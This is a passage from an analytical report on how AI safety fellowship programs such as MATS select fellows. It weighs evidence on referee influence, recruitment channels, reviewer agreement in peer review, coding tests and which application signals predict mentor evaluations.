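
Prior experience could explain most of this pattern. People usually get a referee at a safety organization by working with someone there, and the same work gives them relevant research to describe. Relevant research raised applicants' composite scores and gave mentors something to judge. Mentors might have chosen the same people without looking at who the referees were. MATS concludes that references add little to what other features capture, but its regression included only information about referees, so it can't test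 this claim. Comparing applicants with similar research records would be a better test.

The experience in question is probably more specific than general involvement in the field, because how many kinds of safety activity an applicant had done barely predicted their ranking. The data record only where referees work, so a lukewarm reference from a safety organization counts the same as a glowing one. No AI safety program appears to have published an analysis of what referees write.

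MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compares the types of referees 86 fellows from winter 2026 had with the evaluations mentors later gave them. The 32 fellows with a safety-organization referee received an average evaluation of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the others. The 40 with a referee in academic AI averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for the others.

Fellows with referees from safety organizations did slightly better than the rest. This is weak evidence against favoritism, because they should have done worse if mentors had lowered their standards for them. By the same reasoning, mentors may have overrated referees in academic AI. But the groups are small, and the mentors who rated the fellows had also chosen them.

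For 59 of these fellows, MATS also had scores from central reviewers. The scores explained 18.3% of the variation in mentor evaluations, and adding whether a fellow had a referee from a safety organization didn't change that figure. MATS still recommends drawing mentors' attention to such referees, but I don't think the evidence supports this. Mentors can already read the references, and a prominent label would mostly help people who already have a foothold in the field.

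### What a referee's opinion is worth

A good referee knows things about an applicant that an application form can't reliably show. Someone who has supervised an applicant for six months knows whether they finish projects, admit mistakes and need constant direction. A referral can provide the same kind of information if the person making it knows the applicant's work and cares about their own reputation.

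*Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) derives how much weight doctoral admissions should give a referee's opinion. If a reference has a correlation of r with true ability, a test has a correlation of t, and their errors are independent, the best weight for the reference relative to the test is r(1 − t²)/(t(1 − r²)). When r is 0.6 and t is 0.3, the reference should get 2.8 times the test's weight. If referees exaggerate so much that r falls to 0.2, it should get only 0.6 times the test's weight.

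Referees have reasons to exaggerate. They usually want their applicant to succeed, aren't paid for accuracy, and rarely face a penalty for being wrong. But references can be informative. Bai and colleagues examined 6,320 applications made to a leading economics doctoral program between 2013 and 2019, each with at least three references. They combined the referees' ratings and the wording of their letters into one score. This score mattered more for admission to a top-ten program than a score based on standardized exams.

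For people who applied between 2013 and 2015, the reference score also predicted who would become an assistant professor in a top-ten department, even though referees often disagreed about the same applicant. The reference score was still predictive after adjustment for the rank of the doctoral program, but the exam score was not. The study is observational, and some of the association could exist because well-connected referees also helped applicants get the later jobs.

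Referees who wrote for several applicants had more influence, and their ratings followed applicants' exam scores more closely. One likely reason is that readers can compare their letters. The same probably holds in AI safety, where mentors can interpret praise more easily if they know the person giving it. But well-known researchers can supervise only a limited number of people, and an able applicant who has never worked with one can't get that kind of reference.

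Bai and colleagues also summarize field experiments on hiring. In online experiments by Pallais and Sands (2016), referred workers performed better and were less likely to leave than workers without a referral. Abel and colleagues (2020) found that reference letters made employers more likely to respond to applicants and helped employers choose more able people. These experiments are better evidence than the MATS comparisons that personal recommendations are informative. But they concern ordinary jobs, where turnover and routine performance matter more than in a 12-week research project.

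The same network can leave out suitable people. In a field experiment in Malawi, Beaman and colleagues (2018) found that men referred fewer women even when they could have referred highly qualified ones. Recommendation letters can also differ by group. Dutt and colleagues (2016) studied 1,224 letters for postdoctoral fellowships in the earth sciences and found that women were half as likely as men to get an excellent letter rather than a good one.

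A program can recruit narrowly without lowering its standards. Suppose half of all suitable people are already in AI safety circles, but 90% of referrals go to people in those circles. If a program fills half its places from referrals and the other half in proportion to the suitable population, 70% of its fellows will be insiders. All of them may be good, but the program will still have passed over equally good outsiders.

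### Where applicants come from

Programs have recruited heavily from a few communities, partly on purpose. In 2023, MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety chat groups, on job boards, and on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.) MATS wanted applicants motivated by reducing catastrophic risk, and said its fellows generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities. But the supporting chart showed how 381 people who filled in an interest form had heard of MATS, and most of them presumably never became fellows.

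*How to become an AI safety researcher*, an older guide based on interviews, gives a similar picture of established researchers. All the interviewees were at least familiar with effective altruism or the rationality community, a loose group interested in reasoning well that formed around LessWrong, and most were active in one or both. This is weak evidence about today's fellows, because people who joined the field when it was small had few other ways to hear about it. No program seems to have published a survey of its recent fellows' community membership or how they first heard about it.

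In *EA Survey 2022*, respondents most often first heard of effective altruism through a personal contact (22.6%), followed by 80,000 Hours (13.5%). The share for personal contact was 30.2% among women and non-binary people and 18.4% among men. So word of mouth doesn't always favor the majority group, though the survey covers only people who got involved and leaves out those who were never told about effective altruism.

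Access to a community also depends on where someone lives or studies. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a university group can drastically increase the number of students who enter the field, but it can easily fall apart without strong organizers. A student at a university with a thriving group may hear about a fellowship from someone who has done it, while an equally able student elsewhere has to find it on their own.

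A program's close ties to one community can also put people off. In a comment under *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, a MATS representative suggested that governance researchers might avoid mentoring there because of its links to Berkeley's rationalists and longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future). Applicants might stay away for the same reason.

### Being known to a mentor

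The most striking MATS figures on acquaintance are for the 14 people mentioned earlier who had been through one mentor's trial phase but whose composite scores were too low to advance. Streams ranked 8 of them (57%). MATS also let through 118 other applicants below the usual cutoff because the screening model had recommended them for particular streams. Streams ranked only 13 of these applicants (11%), although their average composite score was slightly higher (2.25, compared with 2.12).

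That gap is far too large to be chance. But the groups differed in more than acquaintance, because the trial had also tested the trainees' research. A mentor who chose one of the trainees had much better evidence than an application form provides. Using that evidence isn't favoritism, though giving the same advantage to someone the mentor knew only from a party or a shared office would be.

### Ways to limit favoritism

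Blind review hides names, employers and referees from the people grading an application. It suits work tests best, and Epoch AI grades its paid hiring task anonymously. It works less well for research proposals, because reviewers in a small field may recognize a project. It is impossible in an interview. No AI safety program appears to have tested whether blind review changes whom it picks.

A program could test how much references affect its choices by having mentors rank applicants before reading their references, then letting the mentors revise the rankings afterward. If the rankings hardly changed, the program could stop asking for references. If they changed a lot, it could check whether the applicants who moved up did better as fellows than the ones they displaced.

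Asking for references later also saves referees time. Summer 2026 applicants named about 3,170 referees whom MATS could classify. If each spent 15 minutes on a reference, the total would be nearly 800 hours. Only 804 applicants reached the mentors, so waiting until that stage would have cut the number of referees roughly in half. For January 2027, MATS contacts referees only for selected candidates.

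Mentors may take a missing reference as a bad sign, so making references optional may not be fairer to people without contacts. In summer 2026, streams ranked 11.5% of applicants with two classified referees and 6.6% of those with one. Applicants with one may have had less experience, so the figures don't show that a missing referee hurt their chances.

After interviewing employers in late 2025, MATS proposed standardized mentor evaluations, which would make references from different mentors easier to compare. If every mentor answered the same questions about every fellow, a later program would depend less on knowing how generous a particular mentor tends to be. This would help only people who have already had a mentor.

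Conflicts of interest need a separate rule. MATS considers them when its advisers rate prospective mentors, but there seems to be no public equivalent for mentors choosing fellows. A program could ask mentors to declare which applicants they know and have a second person review those cases. Banning mentors from evaluating applicants they know would be a mistake, since it would exclude the best information some mentors have.

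Wide advertising matters too, because fair review can't help someone who never heard of the program. For summer 2023, MATS added posts on Twitter and a mention on a popular AI safety video channel. It expected the average applicant to be somewhat weaker, but had not seen a massive influx of applicants when it reported on the change. MATS advertised its autumn 2026 fellowship on an academic mailing list about collections of language data. In its call for summer 2026, it said it welcomes people whom "traditional pipelines may overlook".

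ARENA still prefers narrow channels, so that most applicants already know something about AI safety. That saves reviewers' time, but an advertisement should be judged by how many good candidates it adds, not by the average quality of its applicants. If a new channel brings 200 applicants and only four are suitable, the average falls, but the program has four more good candidates. At 15 minutes per application, finding each of them takes 12.5 hours of reading, which is little compared with a 12-week fellowship. The links in the mailing-list advertisement identify the list as their source, so MATS should be able to find out how far applicants from the list get.

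Work tests give outsiders a way to show ability without knowing anybody. The research-taste exercise predicted mentors' choices about as well as the composite score, but nobody has shown that it reduces the advantage of having contacts. MATS could check this by comparing applicants with similar exercise scores. If mentors still ranked those with referees from safety organizations much more often, the test would not have removed the advantage.

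## How far do reviewers agree?

Referees often disagree about the same applicant, and so do the people who read applications. No AI safety program appears to have published how often two of its readers agree when they score the same application by the same criteria. The best evidence comes from research funders, a machine-learning conference and an experiment with AI safety researchers.

### Why two readers differ

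Suppose one reader gives an application 8 out of 10 and another gives it 5. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, use a classification by Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors, which offers three explanations:

- **Level noise:** one reader gives everybody higher scores than the other does.
- **Pattern noise:** a reader reacts in their own way to certain applications, for example by marking theoretical proposals harder than colleagues do.
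- **Occasion noise:** the same reader would give a different score on another day, because they were tired, rushed or had just read something brilliant.

Fatigue is hard to measure because readers rarely score the same file twice, but there is some evidence about rushed reviews. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) examined reviews for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviews that arrived after the deadline were shorter, gave higher scores and expressed less confidence. Late reviewers may differ from punctual ones in other ways.

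Some disagreement between reviewers is legitimate, because mentors' projects need different skills. Disagreement is a problem when two reviewers assess applicants for the same place by the same criteria, and an applicant's result depends on which of them reads the application.

MATS could roughly separate noise from differences in what projects need by using data it already has, since most applicants chose several streams. If reviewers for two interpretability streams agree about their shared applicants much more often than reviewers for an interpretability stream and a control stream do, the difference probably reflects what the projects need. The remaining disagreement between similar streams would be an upper limit on noise, because even similar projects can need different people.

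Differences in how strict or lenient reviewers are seem to explain little of their disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues analyzed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 grant applications to four Norwegian funders, measuring how far each score fell from the average for that application. Stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Another 24.1% arose because some applications divided reviewers more than others did, and 55.2% remained unexplained. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Specialist mentors in a training program therefore may not agree with each other more than its staff would.

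### Panels that judged the same work

In 2021, the NeurIPS organizers tested their review process by sending 10% of submissions to two separate committees. Neither committee knew that another was reviewing the same paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of 882 papers (23%). If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35%.

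The 23% disagreement rate is low mainly because both committees rejected most papers. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. The earlier experiment that Cortes and Lawrence describe had a similar result in 2014, with the committees disagreeing on 43 of 166 papers.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also calculated what would have happened with stricter and looser standards. The last column below shows the result if both committees had chosen at random.

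| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |
| 22.7% (actual) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |

The bottom row, which covers papers picked for talks or special mention, shows the least agreement. One committee chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, but only three were picked by both. These numbers are small, and the committees also considered whether a talk would interest a broad audience. Still, this row is the most relevant to fellowships, because MATS makes offers to only 5.7% of applicants.

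Reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, did worse. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated the agency's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. It found no agreement on quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer scored consistently, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

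Discussion increased agreement within grant review panels but did not bring different panels closer together. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels. Panel members who reach consensus through discussion may therefore be much more confident in the result than they should be.

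The NIH experiment included only proposals that the agency eventually funded, some at once and others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. This range restriction would lower agreement, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because an experiment with 412 scientists and 48 NIH proposals, half of them unfunded, also found low agreement.

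Reviewers may find it easier to agree on what to reject than on what to accept. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of this gap is an artifact of the scoring scale. Most of the scale lay on the "no" side of the threshold, so two reviewers could give a weak application quite different scores and still both reject it.

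*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among reviewers in a European Union scheme that supports researchers' careers and training. Three experts usually assessed each proposal, and their scores were already close before they met to discuss it.

### Judging AI safety research

The evidence closest to a mentor's task comes from Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*. They wanted to test whether language models can judge AI safety research, and needed dependable human judgments for comparison. Baig and colleagues had a model write 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, using projects pitched to Anthropic's fellows as a starting point. They recruited ten researchers through MATS and Constellation, who had between six months and four years of safety experience. The procedure had three steps:

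1. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, from 1 to 5, and stated their confidence.
2. The four split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements.
3. Each researcher then revised their own scores and confidence.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, whom the researcher hadn't spoken to. Before discussion, researchers agreed with the other pair on the better of two proposals 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After discussion, they agreed 49% of the time across all judgments. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only for judgments where a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion, which made up 65 of 353 comparisons.

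The paper's headline estimate, that experts match the benchmark's labels 77% of the time, comes from filtering the judgments further. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion, and treated that researcher's preference as correct. They let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. To estimate how well another expert would do, they drew a score for each proposal from the other pair of reviewers who had discussed it, so the two scores often came from different people. In the 85 pairs without a tie, the "correct" proposal had the higher score 77.4% of the time.

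So experts agree 77% of the time when one of them sees a large difference and feels sure of it. The estimate ranges from 70% to 82%, depending on which pairs the limit of ten removes. A more common measure, which uses only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. One researcher supplied about 40% of the correct answers. Baig and colleagues used the same data to check that their filters raised agreement, so the estimate may be somewhat too high.

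The researchers had a hard task. The same model wrote all the proposals, and 72% of the scores were 2 or 3, so most proposals were probably close in quality. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. But many mentors spend less time than that on a first look at an application.

The recorded discussions also show why the researchers disagreed. A model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

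| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

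Misreading, confusing text and missing knowledge account for about a third of the cases, and more time or clearer writing could prevent many of them. The top two rows account for 44%, and those disagreements would probably remain after a careful reading because they concern what is true about AI and what matters most. A program can reduce them by choosing reviewers who think alike, but then it will admit fellows who suit one school of thought.

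None of these figures shows who was right. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) points out that TASTE compares models with experts' preferences and has no record of how the research would have turned out. Its own test asks people or models to choose experiments, has a fixed AI assistant run them, and scores the final result. This needs no readers, but each attempt can use 40 hours of processor time, which is far too long for an ordinary application.

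### From papers to applicants

Applications could be easier or harder to judge than papers and grant proposals. A program's pool contains many clearly unsuitable people, so its readers should agree more than NIH reviewers did about proposals that were all good enough to fund. But application readers have to guess what a person will do next, whereas a paper has finished results.

A reliability of 0.3 for one reader is a reasonable working guess. Hesselberg and colleagues cite values of 0.17 to 0.37 for a single reviewer at the US National Science Foundation and 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. At NeurIPS in 2021, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.575 before discussion, which implies a reliability of about 0.31 for a single reviewer if each average came from three reviewers.

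Averaging ratings helps because independent errors partly cancel. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). The table applies this formula to r = 0.3, with 15 minutes per reading and the numbers from MATS's summer 2026 round.

| Readers per application | Reliability of the average | Hours for all 2,203 applicants | Hours for the 804 who reached mentors |
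|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 551 | 201 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 1,102 | 402 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 2,203 | 804 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 3,855 | 1,407 |

A common standard for good reliability is 0.75, which would take seven readers per application. The second reader adds more than any later one.

Even fairly reliable scores leave a lot to chance when few people get in. Suppose two panels' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and follow a bell curve, and each panel takes its top 6%. Someone selected by one panel then has a 26% chance of being selected by the other. If each panel made 126 offers, as MATS did, about 33 people would get offers from both, compared with about eight if the panels chose at random. MATS's final choices also draw on tests and interviews, so its overlap could be higher or lower.

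### What can programs do about it?

Structured rubrics, which describe what earns each score, address the problem found at the NIH, where reviewers saw the same weaknesses but scored them differently. MATS already uses written rubrics, although language models apply them. Hesselberg and colleagues expect only small improvements from clearer criteria and more structured formats. They cite a Norwegian funder where a single reviewer's reliability was still 0.29 after an attempt to raise agreement. The TASTE researchers also had a detailed rubric, which defined a 3 as an idea a fellow might pitch over lunch and a 5 as the work of an experienced full-time researcher.

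Cortes and Lawrence argue that consistent decisions can still be wrong. Two committees that both accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly but choose badly. A rubric carries the same risk, since it can lead every reader to reject the same unusual applicant.

Giving extra readings only to borderline applicants takes much less time than giving them to everyone. Rereading the top 12% of MATS's 2,203 applicants would take about 66 hours. But a noisy first reading decides who counts as borderline. If its reliability were 0.3, about one in ten of the people who truly belong in the top 6% would score below average and never get a second reader. A program can reduce this loss by rereading a random sample of low scorers, which would also show how many good people it is missing.

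It is less clear whether those readers should talk to each other. In TASTE, agreement with outsiders was 59% for one confident researcher, 57% for the averaged scores of two discussion partners, and 68% after discussion. Each figure rests on 70 comparisons or fewer, so the differences could be chance. The NIH panels suggest that discussion mostly produces agreement within a panel. If readers score alone, discuss, and then revise privately, a program keeps the independent scores and could later check whether they were more useful than the revised ones. MATS has several advisers rate each prospective mentor, but it hasn't described anything similar for fellows.

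Standardizing scores by reviewer removes the advantage of having a generous reader. If one reader averages 7 and another averages 5, a 7 from the stricter reader counts for more. But this corrects only for differences in leniency. In the 2014 NeurIPS scores, the variance was 1.28 for quality that reviewers agreed on, 0.24 for general leniency or strictness, and 1.27 for a reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. Removing the leniency variance raises the reliability of one score only from 0.46 to 0.50. Even 0.50 may be too high, because it implies a correlation of 0.75 between committees of three, and the actual correlation was 0.55.

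Standardizing can also do harm when readers see different kinds of applicants. A mentor whose stream attracts unusually strong applicants will rightly give high scores on average, and the adjustment would lower them all. Standardizing works best when a program assigns files at random and each reader scores dozens of them. No AI safety program appears to have described doing this.

The most radical remedy is to stop ranking applicants who are nearly equal. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*, Pier and colleagues recommend a modified lottery, in which reviewers remove the weaker proposals and the funder draws at random from the rest. The case for a lottery is strongest where scores no longer distinguish better candidates from worse ones. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between the scores of 414 accepted papers and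 their later citations, although citations are an imperfect measure of value.

The main objection to a lottery is that a noisy score is still useful. If one reader scores each application with a reliability of 0.3, the top 6% by score would average 1.09 standard deviations above the mean in the quality that readers would agree on. If the program instead drew half of the top 12% at random, the average would fall to 0.91. Reading the top 12% a second time would be a better use of the program's time than a lottery. Mentors might also resist spending 12 weeks with someone chosen by lottery.

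For these reasons, a lottery makes more sense at the central cut than at the final choice. MATS recommends using its composite score as a floor to remove the weakest applicants. The program could send everyone well above the floor to the mentors, reject everyone well below it, and draw lots among the few hundred people close to it, whose scores hardly differ. Mentors would still choose their own fellows, and MATS would learn whether people just below the floor do any worse than those just above it. None of the selection procedures described earlier includes a lottery.

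## Which signals predict later research success?

Even reviewers who agree perfectly about applicants could pick people who turn out to be poor researchers. To learn which signals predict research success, a program has to compare what it knew about its applicants with how they did afterward. MATS appears to be the only AI safety program that has published such comparisons.

### What counts as success?

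Mentors see fellows' work every week, so their evaluations are the most direct measure. MATS asks mentors to rate each fellow's domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the program's mission. But mentors usually chose the fellows they rate, and a strict mentor's 7 may mean the same as a generous mentor's 8.

The four ratings also overlap heavily. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of ratings that captures the most variation among fellows. In each of four cohorts, that combination weighted the four ratings almost equally and explained 60–69% of the variation, compared with about 25% if the ratings were unrelated. This implies an average correlation between the ratings of roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

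MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of a fellow influences every rating. But good researchers may really be better at several things at once, and one mentor's ratings can't separate the two explanations. A second combination of ratings explained another 21–23% of the variation, although MATS's commentary gives 10–15%, so mentors also seem to distinguish something besides overall quality. Mission alignment fitted the general pattern least well in three of the four cohorts, so mentors may be judging motivation separately from skill.

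Publications are easier to count, but they take time. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that 62% of alumni whose last cohort was summer 2024 had published something, compared with 14% of winter 2026 fellows, who had about six months to do so. The rate was 94% among 33 people who apparently stayed for an extension after summer 2024, but MATS had selected them for it and they had more time to finish their work. The rate also depends on what counts as a publication. In an earlier survey, *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 68% of alumni had published alignment research, most commonly as a LessWrong post.

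Employment in the field is a weak measure for comparing signals because almost everyone finds it. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, at least 90% of respondents from each cohort since summer 2024 worked at AI safety organizations, which leaves few failures to predict. The figures may also be unreliable. For one group of 18 respondents, the table lists 94% at safety organizations and 100% at frontier AI companies, so the categories overlap or the figures contain errors. Employers may also use coding tests much like the program's, in which case a coding score could predict who gets a job without predicting who does good research.

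Influence on the field is closest to what programs want, but it comes late and is hard to measure. MATS believes that most of its impact comes from a small number of exceptional people (*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*). A correlation across 70 fellows mostly reflects the more typical ones. At the end of the Winter 2023-24 program, mentors judged 77% of 56 fellows able to write a first-author paper for a top conference and 16% able to found a new safety organization. Nobody seems to have published how those predictions turned out.

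These measures also correlate only weakly with one another. MATS has reviewers grade a research plan that each fellow writes during the program. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 between these grades and mentor evaluations in three cohorts. The grades' correlations with the number of later publications were 0.03, −0.04 and 0.04. A signal that predicts one kind of success may therefore be a poor predictor of another.

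### Coding scores and mentor evaluations

In three MATS cohorts, applicants with higher scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding assessment, were more likely to get in, but mentors didn't rate higher-scoring fellows any better. The correlations in the table come from MATS, and the approximate 95% intervals are calculated from those correlations and the sample sizes.

| Cohort | Applicants with a score | AUC for admission | Fellows with a score and an evaluation | Correlation with evaluation | Approximate interval |
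|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025 | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 | −0.36 to +0.16 |
| Summer 2025 | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 | −0.40 to +0.05 |
| Winter 2026 | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 | −0.21 to +0.25 |

Each cohort's interval is wide, but combining the three gives a more precise estimate. The average correlation, weighted by sample size, is −0.09, with an interval from −0.23 to +0.05. Any positive correlation among people who got in is therefore probably small.

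Selectors could see the scores, so the AUC for admission partly reflects their use of them. MATS also gave a zero to anyone it caught cheating, which makes low scores look more predictive of rejection than they are. Still, scores were associated with admission as early as winter 2023–24, when MATS first used the test. In that round, 40% of accepted fellows had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants who took the test.

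Coding scores had correlations of −0.09, −0.08 and −0.04 with mentors' ratings of research execution, the rating that coding skill should help most. The negative correlations with mission alignment were clearer, at −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14, so mentors tended to see better coders as less committed to the program's goals. MATS describes all these correlations as small and inconsistent, but the average for mission alignment is −0.25, with an interval from −0.38 to −0.11.

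In 2026, MATS advanced 14 applicants because of their coding scores alone, and streams ranked 5 of them. That result reflects mentors' choices and can't show how well such applicants do as fellows.

### Are coding tests useless?

MATS recommended dropping the coding score or giving it less weight in selection. That is reasonable advice for ranking applicants who can already program. But the correlations cover only people who got in, so they don't show that the test is useless for the whole applicant pool.

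A standard formula corrects for range restriction. If r is the correlation among fellows, and U is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among fellows, the estimated correlation in the whole pool is Ur/√(1 + r²(U² − 1)). The spread here is the standard deviation. Suppose the correlation among fellows is 0.20 and selection halved the spread, so U is 2:

1. The top of the fraction is 2 × 0.20 = 0.40.
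2. The bottom is √(1 + 0.04 × 3) = 1.06.
3. The corrected correlation is 0.40/1.06, or about 0.38.

The formula can nearly double a weak correlation, but it leaves zero unchanged and makes a negative correlation more negative. Even the upper end of MATS's combined interval, +0.05, would rise to only about 0.11. This simple kind of range restriction therefore can't explain why the coding score failed to predict later research success.

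But the formula assumes that the program selected people on the test alone. MATS's mentors also considered research experience, written answers and interviews, and could admit a weak programmer who was strong elsewhere. Suppose a program grades coding and research experience from 1 to 5, both matter equally, and it admits three people whose coding and research grades are 5 and 3, 4 and 4, and 3 and 5. All three should do equally well, so their coding grades don't correlate with their performance. The program would still have been wrong to ignore coding, because an applicant with 1 for coding and 3 for research would have done worse than any of them.

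A slightly more realistic model shows how much this could hide. Suppose a program admits the top 10% of applicants based on coding and other strengths. It gives coding enough weight that coding scores predict admission with an AUC of about 0.73, the average in MATS's three cohorts. The other strengths are unrelated to coding among applicants and have a correlation of 0.50 with later performance.

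| Correlation of coding with performance, all applicants | Correlation among those admitted |
|---|---|
| 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 0.10 | −0.09 |
| 0.20 | +0.01 |
| 0.30 | +0.12 |

In this model, a test with a true correlation of 0.20 would appear to have no predictive value among fellows, and a test with no predictive value would show a negative correlation. MATS's average of −0.09 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.10, and the upper end of its interval to about 0.24. These estimates depend on how well the other strengths predict performance. If those strengths had a correlation of 0.30 with performance instead of 0.50, the average of −0.09 would correspond to a true correlation of only 0.02.

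The negative correlation with mission alignment fits this account, since mentors may have admitted weaker programmers for their commitment. But MATS's regressions are evidence against a large hidden effect. Coding still had a small or negative coefficient when they controlled for education, résumé experience and, in the later two cohorts, human reviewers' scores. The regressions couldn't include everything mentors saw, such as interviews.

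Coding scores in this range therefore probably have at most a weak relation to performance. A low cutoff could still be worthwhile for projects that require programming, because MATS has few fellows who program badly and can't say how such people would do. The newer assessment, in which applicants use an AI assistant, measures somewhat different skills and needs to be compared with later work separately.

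### Predicting from the whole application

A combination of features should predict better than any single feature. MATS used coding scores, education and résumé experience to predict mentor evaluations, and added four human review scores for the later two cohorts. The usual measure of predictive accuracy is R², the share of the variation in evaluations that the features together explain.

Adding a feature to a model raises R², even if the feature is irrelevant. With p useless features and n people, chance alone gives an average R² of p/(n − 1). MATS seems to have used five features for the first cohort below and nine for the others. The last column applies the standard adjustment for the number of features.

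| Cohort | Fellows | Variation explained | Expected by chance | Explained after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025 | 57 | 8% | 9% | About 0% |
| Summer 2025 | 67 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| Winter 2026 | 55 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

The first result is no better than chance. The second would be unlikely to arise by chance, while features with no predictive value would match the third about one time in ten. MATS writes that applications explain at most about 25% of the variation, but its table gives unadjusted figures of 34% and 26%. The adjusted figures are below 25%.

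Most of the useful information seems to have come from human judgment. Reviewers scored applicants on research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. In a comparison by MATS, those four scores explained 16% of the variation in performance among 86 fellows from summer 2025 and 18% among 59 from winter 2026. After adjustment, both figures are about 12%, or a correlation of 0.35. A model's counts of the skills on each résumé explained 5% and 6%, about what chance would produce. Because the two cohorts gave similar results, the review scores are the best-supported signal of performance in the MATS data, though the data don't show which of the four matters most.

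Predictions of publication are much less convincing. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 in four cohorts and calls this a moderate signal. But MATS tested each model on the same people used to fit it, in samples of only 21 to 87. With five to nine features and samples this small, even features unrelated to publication would typically produce an AUC of roughly 0.7 to 0.9. MATS also found that, in the later two cohorts, an applicant's publication record contributed most to the predictions. This is plausible, since people who have published know how to do it again, but these models provide no real evidence for it.

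Combining signals gives a clearer pattern when the outcome is mentors' choices. MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* counts how many of five signals, including the composite, coding and research-taste scores, each summer 2026 applicant was above the median on. Streams ranked 9% of applicants who were above the median on none and 67% of the 24 who were above it on all five. Yet the count predicted ranking about as well as the composite score alone (AUCs of 0.680 and 0.678). Applicants who skipped the taste exercise couldn't earn a point for it, and streams ranked them less often anyway, so the count exaggerates the value of agreement.

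Engineers outside MATS designed the five-hour task for the stream run by Anthropic and OpenAI, so it provides a different check. Among the 87 people who completed it, MATS found that task scores correlated at 0.05 with the composite and 0.15 with coding scores. Both results are compatible with no relation, but also with a moderate one in a less selected group. The upper end of the composite's interval is 0.26, which would become 0.47 if selection had halved the spread of scores.

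People with higher mathematics grades were less likely to score above the median on the task (AUC 0.34, interval 0.23 to 0.46), as were people with higher soft skills grades (0.39, interval 0.28 to 0.50). Applicants who were good at mathematics or communication may have reached this stage despite weaker engineering, the same kind of trade-off that can hide the value of coding scores. The task measured engineering skill during the application, so even a high correlation wouldn't have shown that the composite predicts research success.

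Mentor evaluations also changed little while MATS changed how it selected people. The four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026 averaged 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10. The share of fellows rated 8 or higher varied more, at 22%, 33%, 25% and 40%. Both winter cohorts were rated higher than both summer ones, so comparing cohorts from the same season is fairer. The share rated 8 or higher rose by three percentage points between the summers and seven between the winters, and either rise could be due to chance.

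MATS concludes that the applicant pool limits quality more than the selection process does. Mentors' ratings can't show that, because mentors may judge fellows against others they have supervised. If fellows improved every year and mentors' expectations rose with them, average ratings would stay flat. MATS first used the composite score to choose its summer 2026 fellows. Mentors should have rated them by now, but no comparison appears to be public.

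### Evidence from jobs and graduate schools

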